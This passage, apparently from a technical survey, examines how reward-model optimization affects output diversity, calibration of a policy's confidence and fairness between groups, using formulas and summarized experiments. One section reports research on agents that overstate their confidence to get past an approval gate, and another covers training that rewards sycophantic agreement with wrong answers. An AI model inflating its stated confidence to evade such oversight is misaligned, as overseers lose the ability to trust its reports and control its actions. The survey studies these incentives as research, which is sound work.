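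*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a countermeasure that needs careful tuning. The paper's method divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. With rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, such a policy would reproduce the split.

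### A set of reward functions that vote

All of these methods keep a single reward function. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several, each with a weight, and trains a separate policy on each. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of reward functions that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, functions with 60% of the weight score A higher and the rest score B higher. A developer can then sample a policy according to the weights, show the user answers from several policies, or let the user choose a policy.

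The set of reward functions can be small. Halpern and colleagues consider drawing k people at random and using one reward function for each. The squared error of the functions' vote share averages p(1−p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions keep the average squared error to at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for one prompt.

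In practice, the reward models are trained one after another, each on the errors that the previous ones left. On four datasets with several ratings per comparison, sets of only two to four models based on Llama-3-8B often had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve. The comparison treats a single function as assigning 100% to the higher-scoring answer, which gives a squared error of 0.16 on a pair where raters split 60–40. An ordinary reward model that predicts 60% would have no error on that pair. The baseline therefore represents what a strongly optimized policy does with a reward model, not what the reward model predicts.

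The definition rests on the same assumption about policies. It treats each policy as always choosing the answer its own reward function scores higher, which holds only as β approaches zero. Suppose 60% of the functions score A one point higher and 40% score B one point higher. If a developer samples from the KL-optimal policies according to weight, A appears this often:

| β | Reference policy gives A 50% | Reference policy gives A 99% |
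|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% |

Strong optimization destroys the split when there is a single reward function, but it is necessary here. It also exposes every policy in the set to overoptimization of its own reward. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that they assume strong optimization to keep the problem tractable. They did not train the policies, but they had each reward model rank 100 sampled answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the models often ranked them differently. Even a set that matched people's pairwise preferences perfectly might not reproduce the split among three or more answers, because pairwise comparisons don't determine what share of people would rank each answer first.

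### Opinions before and after post-training

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement. It compares three base models, which had only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans. In one test, the models answered in their own words as survey participants, and a language model sorted the answers into the survey's four options. In the other, the models estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. The table gives the average distance from the real split, meaning the share of answers that would have to change to match it.

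| Model | Answering as participants: base | Post-trained | Estimating the split: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Choosing the four options equally often would give 0.27, so the base models were hardly better than an even spread on this measure, though they did better on one that gives credit for near misses. The post-trained models were much worse than an even spread, even though the researchers sampled them at a high temperature to encourage variety. But two of the three estimated the split more accurately than their base versions, so post-training had made their answers less representative without removing their ability to estimate public opinion.

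Other evidence supports this, with exceptions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models predict human behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, though the average difference is small. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tested how well OLMo-2-7B models from four successive training stages estimate opinion splits. Post-training made the estimates more accurate on one collection of surveys and less accurate on two others.

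None of these comparisons isolates optimization against a reward model, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured each stage separately in three versions of Olmo 3 7B. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

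| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss came before any preference optimization, so the KL-optimal formula can explain only part of it. The Think version was fine-tuned on answers from just two other models, which may be why its drop was so steep. The reinforcement learning stage used automatically checkable rewards, and in Think it had no KL penalty, so it is a poor test of training on human preferences. The 23-point loss in Instruct is closer to such a test.

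On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity, but its answers still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those contradictions reflect a range of views or inconsistency.

### When a lost split is a fault

For a factual question, concentration is what a developer wants. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer and 40% make a mistake, a policy that matched the split would repeat the mistake 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accordingly ask for matching only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. (Whether the policy's stated confidence should reflect the raters' doubt is a separate matter.)

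Some of the measured loss of diversity is useful in this way. Karouzos and colleagues attribute about 62% of the loss on a set of programming problems to the removal of wrong answers. But on prompts with strict formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. In creative writing, the post-trained models' stories were much more alike, but a language-model judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

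Even on matters of taste, a 60–40 split can mean different things. If 60% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, a policy that only gives A fails the second group. But if everyone slightly prefers A and chooses inconsistently, that policy serves everyone. Halpern and colleagues note that pooled comparisons cannot distinguish such cases without the raters' identities.

On contested political questions, they would often rather have a neutral answer than a policy that mirrors the population. A policy can also give every user the same answer and still convey the split, by reporting what share of people hold each view. The survey results suggest that post-trained models are fairly good at this. Losing the split does matter when an application needs varied answers, as with simulated survey participants or suggestions for people with different tastes.

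## Whether the policy's own confidence stays calibrated

A language model can also indicate how likely its answer is to be correct, and users rely on this to decide which answers to check. A calibrated reward model does not make these estimates reliable, because its scores measure the quality of the answers, not the policy's confidence in them.

### Two forms of confidence

A policy's confidence can be measured from its probabilities or from what it writes. A policy that gives option B 70% of the probability on a multiple-choice question has 70% confidence in B. For open questions, researchers sample many answers, group those with the same meaning, and use the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. The policy can also state its confidence by writing something like "Confidence: 90%" as part of its answer. The two measures can disagree, since a policy might give the same answer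 in every sample and still write that it is only 60% sure.

A reward for correctness affects them differently. Suppose an output consists of a solution a and a stated confidence q, and the reward depends only on the solution. The KL-optimal policy is then

$$\pi^{*}(a,q\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(q\mid x,a)$$

The last factor does not contain the reward, so for any given solution, the optimized policy states the same confidence as the reference policy, however well calibrated the reward model is. The policy's calibration error can still fall because its accuracy changes. If the reference policy always states 90% and is right 60% of the time, the gap is 30 points. Raising accuracy to 80% cuts the gap to 10 points, although the policy is no better at estimating its own uncertainty.

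Optimization tends to make the policy's probabilities too extreme. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30% on a set of similar questions, and A is correct on 70% of them. The reward model doesn't distinguish between these questions either, so it scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. Both models are perfectly calibrated. At β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy gives A a probability of 99%, but A is still correct on only 70% of the questions.

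### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining, by contrast, pushes a model toward calibration. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this also calibrates a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. They prove one step of this argument in full and support the rest with weaker theorems and experiments.

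The tests covered models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of these answer styles. Miscalibration in a reasoning model can therefore have causes other than its reward.

The best-known early comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after post-training. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of optimizing a reward.

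Not every kind of further training has this effect. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compares models that process both images and text before and after fine-tuning, and finds that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a correctness reward. They trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on that dataset and three others. They measured confidence by how far 16 sampled answers agreed in meaning. The average ECE went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. The changes are small, but all three models had already been post-trained, so the main loss of calibration may have come earlier.

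### Reward models that favor stated confidence

A reward model trained on human comparisons scores the whole answer, including any statement of confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether that statement affects the score. They made two copies of each answer from RewardBench, one ending with a random confidence between 7 and 10 and the other with a random confidence between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse answer had high confidence, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before.

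By the covariance identity, optimizing such a reward should make high stated confidence more common. Any other part of the reward that discourages hedging, such as a length penalty, would also tend to raise stated confidence.

The results in Leng and colleagues' table are more mixed than their conclusion that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. For Llama3-8B, PPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six datasets with two prompting styles each. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Those numbers are consistent with a policy that stated nearly 100% confidence both before and after training and became right more often. For Mistral-7B, the changes were small and mixed.

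The training prompts in those runs didn't include a request for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias had few scores to affect. The researchers also ran PPO with that request added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The ECE of Llama3-8B then rose above its starting level in nine of the twelve comparisons. This is better evidence that the bias matters, although it comes from one training run per model, and adding the requests also changed the training data.

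They propose two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that people chose and low stated confidence on answers that people rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1, scores the remaining answer as r̂, and pays

$$\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

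where r̄ is a running average of recent scores. High confidence therefore earns a bonus on answers that score above average and a penalty on the rest.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, without reasoning first. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

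| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Both corrections lowered the ECE, but neither made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A policy that wrote "77%" after every answer would have an ECE near zero and an AUROC of 0.5. PPO-C also has a design flaw. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the reward is always highest at 0% or 100%. A policy that expects to score only slightly above average still gets the most reward by stating 100%.

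### Training a model to agree with wrong answers

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding sycophancy damages the calibration of a model's probabilities. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 750 steps. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for words that express certainty. Sahoo also trained a control model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. All the models then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and Sahoo measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option.

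| | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Supervised control | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Sycophancy reward | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The ECE rose by 0.006 over the starting model (p = 0.38) and by about 0.005 over the control (p = 0.41). Chance could easily produce differences this small, so they don't show the collapse that the paper's title describes. Sahoo calls the effect directional but not statistically significant. The starting model often resisted planted answers, correcting them in two of three sampled prompts before training, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the effect.

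Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The reward favored confident wording as well as agreement, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The test questions contained no user opinions, so they couldn't detect overconfidence that appears only when a user suggests an answer. Sahoo also describes the starting model both as raw pretrained weights and as instruction-tuned, so it is unclear what the baseline represents.

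After training, Sahoo used 200 of the questions to fit a correction to each model's probabilities. The ECE on the other 800 fell to 0.042 for the sycophancy-trained model, 0.037 for the control and 0.060 for the starting model. Sahoo interprets the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage from the reward, but the starting model, which never received that reward, had a higher ECE than both.

### Why a scoring rule changes the outcome

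A developer who wants honest stated confidence has to include it in the reward. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual correctness reward:

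$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\big(q-\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

If an answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the policy does best by stating the true probability. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average if the policy states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. An answer with a 40% chance earns at most 0.16 on average.

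Without the correctness term, the policy could get a perfect score by answering nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under the Brier penalty alone, a policy that states its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for the 70% answer and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues note that adding a correctness reward of 1 does not fix every scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated at 50% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.19, which is still less than the 0 for nonsense stated at 0%.

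The argument describes the policy with the highest reward, but a KL penalty can keep training from reaching that policy. For a given solution, the KL-optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each statement q by exp(−(q − p)²/β). Suppose the true probability p is 60%, and the reference policy states 95% twenty times as often as 60%. At β = 0.1, optimization favors 60% by a factor of only 3.4, so the policy still states 95% about six times as often as 60%.

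Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed some of the supporting paragraphs, so many questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. They trained one model with a reward for correctness alone and another with the combined reward, and also tested both on six other datasets.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
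|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward improved calibration on HotpotQA and worsened it elsewhere. In both cases, the ECE equals the error rate and the AUROC is 0.50, as they would be if the policy always stated 100% confidence. The base model's average stated confidence was at most 93%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose enough to outweigh the increase in confidence, but on the other datasets accuracy barely changed. The policy was never asked to state its confidence during training, and without a KL penalty, nothing kept its stated confidence near the starting level.

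The combined reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, and halved the base model's calibration error on the other datasets. It also raised the AUROC to 0.69 and 0.68, so stated confidence became informative, which it was not under PPO-C. A second model trained to predict whether the answers were correct had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere.

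Most of the gain came from the reward, not from the instructions that told the combined-reward policy to reason about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the policy trained on correctness, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The combined-reward policy had an ECE of 0.09 even without that reasoning. But an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the policy sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

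Yu and colleagues later trained their three models with the same combined reward and got weaker results, with an ECE on HotpotQA between 0.18 and 0.24, compared with 0.03 in the earlier study. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the later models started from post-trained weights and had to answer from memory, without supporting paragraphs. Their stated confidence also varied between samples that gave the same answer.

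### A calibration reward that ignores accuracy

Yu and colleagues instead train the policy with a reward that depends on agreement among eight sampled answers to each question. A correct answer gets a higher reward when the others agree with it, and a wrong answer gets a higher reward when the others differ from it. If this works, the policy will give consistent answers when it is right and varied answers when it is wrong, so agreement will indicate how far to trust an answer.

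Used alone, this reward made the policy almost useless. In a run with Llama on HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. Yu and colleagues explain the failure with an exact formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average reward for a group of answers is

$$\alpha\,\bar p_{C}+(1-\alpha)(1-\bar p_{I})$$

where α is the share of correct answers, p̄_C is how often the other answers agree with a correct one, and p̄_I is how often they agree with a wrong one. Suppose two of the eight answers are correct and the six wrong ones are all different. The reward is 0.79. If the policy replaces the two correct answers with two more different wrong ones, the reward rises to 1. Eight identical correct answers would also earn 1, but a policy that is seldom right can more easily learn to give varied wrong answers.

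AUROC didn't reveal the failure. It ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 during that run because confidence still separated the few correct answers from the many wrong ones. Adding the correctness reward solved the problem. With both rewards, Llama reached 27% accuracy on HotpotQA with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 31% and 0.26 with the correctness reward alone. For each of the three models, the combination had the lowest average ECE across the four datasets of the methods tested.

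### When approval depends on stated confidence

Even with a proper scoring rule, honesty may not pay if high confidence brings some other benefit. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that must state its confidence before acting. They prove that it can't always be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and free to act without human help. The argument has these premises:

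- A gate decides whether the agent may act, and approves only if its stated confidence reaches a threshold.
- The agent knows the chance that its action will succeed, and the overseer doesn't.
- On some tasks, the most helpful action has a chance of success below the threshold.
- Calibration means that the stated confidence equals the chance of success on each individual task.

Suppose the gate's threshold is 80% and the most helpful action has a 60% chance of success. An agent that is both helpful and calibrated chooses that action and states 60% confidence, so the gate blocks it. To get approval, the agent must overstate its confidence or choose a safer, less useful action. The proof relies only on this conflict, which nearly restates the gate's purpose of stopping actions that are too likely to fail.

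The result about incentives is more informative. It adds two premises: a proper scoring rule affects the agent's reward, and so does approval. Let w_C be the weight on the Brier score, w_A the weight on approved work, and R the value of the task. Raising a statement from the true probability p to the threshold t costs w_C(t − p)² and gains w_A·R, so overstatement pays whenever

$$w_A R>w_C\,(t-p)^2$$

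In the example, (t − p)² is 0.04, so overstating confidence increases the reward whenever approval adds more than 4% of the weight on calibration. A better reward model would not remove this incentive, because it exists even when the scores are exactly right.

An overseer who knows the weights can still make good decisions. Suppose approval is worth 4% of the calibration weight, and the overseer wants to allow actions with at least a 60% chance of success. The overseer can do this by setting the threshold at 80%. Agents with chances between 60% and 80% will state 80% and get approval, while those below 60% would lose more by overstating their chances than they would gain from approval. The threshold therefore lets through the right actions even though many of the stated chances are false. If approval is worth more than 16% of the calibration weight, even a threshold of 100% will let through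 some actions with less than a 60% chance of success.

The impossibility disappears under the weaker definition of calibration that ECE measures. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and the other half 75%, and the threshold for approval is 80%. An agent that always states 85% has an ECE of zero, always gets approval and always takes the most helpful action. Its statements are useless for deciding which tasks to check, but an audit based on ECE would not detect this.

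Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive with best-of-N selection on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. They measured Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in each answer as the answer's average token probability. Picking the best of 32 answers by Brier score alone halved the average squared error. Adding a large bonus for confidence above the threshold made the error 41% higher than without the bonus. With a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the answers selected on tasks below the model's reliable competence had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, up from 19% without selection. The pattern also appeared with two other models. But the researchers wrote the bonus into the selection rule, which almost guaranteed a preference for answers just above the threshold. They did not train a policy, and whether one would learn to overstate its confidence remains untested.

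They describe two ways to remove the incentive, both of which take some autonomy away from the agent. An enforced rule can send tasks to a person or a more capable system when confidence is below the threshold. Alternatively, the gate can use confidence estimates from a separate critic that gets no reward for approval. The critic needs as much knowledge of the task as the agent has, because errors near the threshold let unsafe actions through.

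Few of the systems discussed so far meet all the premises. A chat assistant trained with ordinary RLHF has no scoring rule in its reward, and usually no gate, so its overconfidence needs another explanation, such as the bias that Leng and colleagues measured. Damani and colleagues' policy has a scoring rule but gains nothing from approval. The premises fit an agent trained on both calibration and the amount of work it completes, if it needs a high enough stated confidence to act without review. The act might be changing code, using a tool or answering a customer. Lovén and colleagues mention coding agents, medical systems and self-driving cars as illustrations, not as documented cases of such training. If an agent's reward doesn't depend on approval, the gate still limits its autonomy but creates no incentive to inflate its confidence.

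## Whether equal treatment of groups carries over to the policy

A reward model that treats groups equally can still produce a policy that treats them unequally. Whether this happens depends on what "equally" means and on how the reference policy treated the groups.

### Users, annotators and people described in answers

Prompts can be divided by the group of users who send them, such as men or women asking for career advice. Optimization works on each prompt separately, so it never moves probability from one user's answers to another's. It affects the gap between groups only by changing how the policy answers the prompts within each group.

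When groups are defined by the people an answer describes, answers to the same prompt can belong to different groups. If a user asks for a story about a surgeon, some answers have a female surgeon and others a male one, and optimization can move probability directly from one group to the other. The same is true of dialects when the policy could reply in more than one.

Training data can be grouped by who annotated it. If a reward model predicts one group of annotators' choices better than another's, the policy will suit the first group's tastes better, even when no prompt or answer mentions a group.

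The terms also vary between papers. For instance, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "reward unfairness" for any kind of reward bias, not only bias between groups of people.

### Definitions for scores and for outputs

Choi and colleagues apply their three parity definitions to a reward model's probabilities. The usual parity definitions for decisions compare how often each group gets a particular output.

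| | Reward model (Choi and colleagues) | Policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average probability given to the preferred answer is equal across groups | Each group gets the output equally often |
| Equalized odds | The same, separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and incorrectly | Each group gets the output equally often among cases with the same true outcome |
| Conditional parity | The same, within each level of a permitted attribute such as age | Each group gets the output equally often within each level |

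For an output E, a group S, a true outcome Y and a permitted attribute U, the definitions in the last column require these probabilities to be the same for every group i:

$$P(E\mid S=i),\qquad P(E\mid S=i,\,Y=y),\qquad P(E\mid S=i,\,U=u)$$

In a bail decision, the true outcome is whether the defendant reoffends, so equalized odds requires equal rates of false alarms and of correct warnings across groups. The version for reward models replaces this external outcome with whether the model ranks the pair correctly, so a system can satisfy one version and fail the other.

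Choi and colleagues call conditional parity "counterfactual fairness". That term usually refers to the harder question of whether the same person would have been treated the same way if they had belonged to another group. Conditional parity only compares averages over different people who share an attribute.

Parity of reward scores between groups does not guarantee parity of policy outputs. Suppose the reference policy gives ambitious and cautious career advice equally often to groups A and B. People in group A prefer ambitious advice, people in group B prefer cautious advice, and the reward model scores the preferred kind one point higher in each group. The distribution of scores is identical for the two groups, and the average probability given to the preferred answer is 73% in both. At β = 1, the KL-optimal policy gives ambitious advice to 73% of group A and 27% of group B. This difference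 may be what both groups want, or it may reinforce a stereotype.

### When two groups of answers keep their shares

For groups of answers to the same prompt, there is a condition that does guarantee equal treatment. Let two groups of answers have shares q₁ and q₂ under the reference policy. As in the calibration proof, suppose optimization multiplies each answer's probability by a weight w that depends only on its score. The new share of group i is then

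$$q_i'=q_i\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w(r)\mid \text{group } i\big]$$

If the two groups' scores have the same distribution, the two expectations are equal for any w. Both shares are therefore multiplied by the same factor, and their ratio doesn't change. If the two groups contain all the answers, the shares must still add up to one, so neither share changes.

The converse also holds for bounded scores. If the KL-optimal policy preserves the two shares at every β, then the average of exp(r/β) is the same in both groups at every β. Those averages determine the whole distribution of scores, so the two groups have the same distribution.

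Equal average scores are not enough. When a group's scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average weight before normalization is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mu}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\Big)$$

Suppose half of the reference policy's stories have a male surgeon and half a female one. Both groups have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 1 for one group and 1.5 for the other. At β = 1, the group with the wider spread gets 65% of the probability, and at β = 0.5 it gets 92%. With best-of-N, its share is still 50% at N = 2, because each group has the higher score in half of the mixed pairs, but it rises to 55% at N = 4, 73% at N = 16 and 88% at N = 64.

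An auditor could not correct this with a fixed bonus, because the bonus needed to keep the shares equal depends on β. The narrower group would need an average score 0.625 higher at β = 1 and 1.25 higher at β = 0.5.

In practice, the spreads are likely to differ between groups. If a reward model was trained on few examples of one group, its errors on that group will probably be larger. Optimization may then favor that group, and most audits would not detect this because they compare averages.

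### A theorem about transfer from reward to policy

Choi and colleagues make the strongest claim that fairness carries over. Their method, Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), trains a reward model on human comparisons while limiting its disparity between groups:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; L(\phi)+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi)$$

Here φ denotes the reward model's parameters, L is the ordinary training loss, and C measures how far the model violates the chosen parity constraint. Training alternates between improving the reward model and raising the penalties λ on constraints it still violates. The constraints compare every group with a single reference group, so their number grows in proportion to the number of groups rather than the number of pairs.

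A first result bounds the reward model's remaining disparity between groups. The bound shrinks with more training and with more data from the smallest group. The proof assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, so the bound may not hold for the models in the experiments.

The theorem about transfer compares a FARO reward with a plain reward fitted to the same data without constraints. If developers optimize two policies from the same reference policy at the same β, then

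$$\Delta(\pi^{\text{fair}})\le\Delta(\pi^{\text{plain}})+\varepsilon$$

where Δ is the largest disparity between groups and ε is the reward model's remaining disparity. The proof starts from the KL-optimal formula. It observes that larger reward gaps between answers produce larger gaps in their probabilities. It then infers that a reward with less disparity between groups must produce a policy with less disparity between groups.

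The observation is correct for two answers to the same prompt, but the inference about groups doesn't follow, because the policy's disparity also depends on the reference policy. Suppose each prompt has one good and one bad answer, and people always prefer the good one. The reference policy gives the good answer 50% of the time in group 1 and 20% of the time in group 2. The table compares two rewards at β = 1. The margin is the good answer's reward minus the bad answer's.

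| Margin in group 1 | Margin in group 2 | Reward disparity | Good answers, group 1 | Good answers, group 2 | Policy disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 40% | 33 points |
| 1 | 2.39 | 18.5 points | 73% | 73% | 0 |

The reward with no disparity between groups leads to a policy that treats group 2 much worse, with a gap slightly larger than the original 30 points. The reward with a large disparity leads to a policy with no disparity.

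The theorem concerns rewards fitted to the same data, and it fails in that case too. Suppose 73% of people in group 1 and 92% in group 2 choose the good answer. With unlimited data, plain training learns margins of 1 and 2.39, and the policy again has no gap. Suppose training must also make the average probability given to the chosen answer equal in the two groups. If the groups are equally large, the best fit then has margins of about 1.5 and 0.7, and the policy gives the good answer to 82% of group 1 and 34% of group 2, a gap of 48 points. The constraint lowers the margin in group 2 because people there agree more, but the reference policy also needed the most correction in that group.

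### What remains true

With two answers per prompt, the KL-optimal formula gives an exact relation. Let G be the difference between the groups in the log-odds of the good answer, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the margins. Then

$$G_{\text{policy}}=G_{\text{reference}}+\frac{\Delta_1-\Delta_2}{\beta}$$

Equal margins leave the reference policy's gap in log-odds unchanged, as in the first career-advice example. If the reference policy has no gap and the margins are equal for the same kind of answer, the optimized policy has no gap either, however strong the optimization. This guarantee requires parity in the reference policy as well as in the reward.

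If the reference policy has a gap, the reward must favor the disadvantaged group by an amount that depends on β to remove it. In the example, the margin in group 2 must be larger by 1.39 at β = 1 and by 0.139 at β = 0.1. When prompts have many possible answers, the relation still holds for each prompt with β log(m₁/m₀) in place of the margin, where m₁/m₀ is the ratio from the yes/no formula.

Choi and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality to bound the optimized policy's disparity by the reference policy's disparity plus √(2·KL), with the KL divergence averaged over all prompts. The bound holds for two equally common groups but can fail when one group is small, because that group's prompts barely affect the average.

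Suppose one user in ten belongs to group 2, and the reference policy gives everyone the good answer half the time. If optimization raises that rate to 70% for group 2 only, the average KL divergence is 0.008 nats. With this average, the bound allows a gap of 13 points between the groups, but the actual gap is 20. Calculating the KL divergence separately for each group and using the larger figure gives a valid bound.

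### Tests of fair reward models

In a preliminary test on US census data, FARO predicted whether people had jobs. Its parity constraint reduced the demographic parity gap from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy stayed at about 88%. The expected calibration error also fell slightly, from 0.115 to 0.105.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models for language models on PRISM, whose comparisons come from participants with known demographics, and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is to say so. The bias score measures how far the wrong answers lean toward the stereotype, with 0 meaning no lean.

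| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Conditional parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Accuracy on these questions changed little for Gemma and Qwen and rose by 2 to 4 points for Phi-3.

These are measurements of the reward model, not of a policy trained on it. The researchers had the reward model score each multiple-choice option and counted the highest-scoring one as the answer, whereas a policy trained at a moderate β would keep some of the reference policy's preferences. The baseline is also the original language model, not a reward model trained without the constraint, which is the comparison the theorem is about. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the fairness constraints from the effect of training on PRISM.

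The groups also differ, because PRISM's demographics describe the people who made the comparisons, while BBQ's stereotypes concern people described in the questions. Treating annotators equally might reduce stereotypes about the people described, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

An experiment with HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many kinds of people, comes closer to testing a policy. The researchers generated ten answers per prompt, kept the one the reward model ranked highest, and had a separate classifier score its toxicity. They then divided that score by the toxicity of answers generated without reranking. For Gemma, the ratio was 0.71 at baseline and between 0.19 and 0.46 with FARO. It fell only slightly for the other two models, from 1.01 to between 0.93 and 1.00 for Phi-3 and from 0.95 to about 0.91–0.94 for Qwen.

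Reranking ten samples is best-of-N with N = 10, which is a mild form of optimization. The experiment measures toxicity, not parity between groups.

### Disparities in existing reward models

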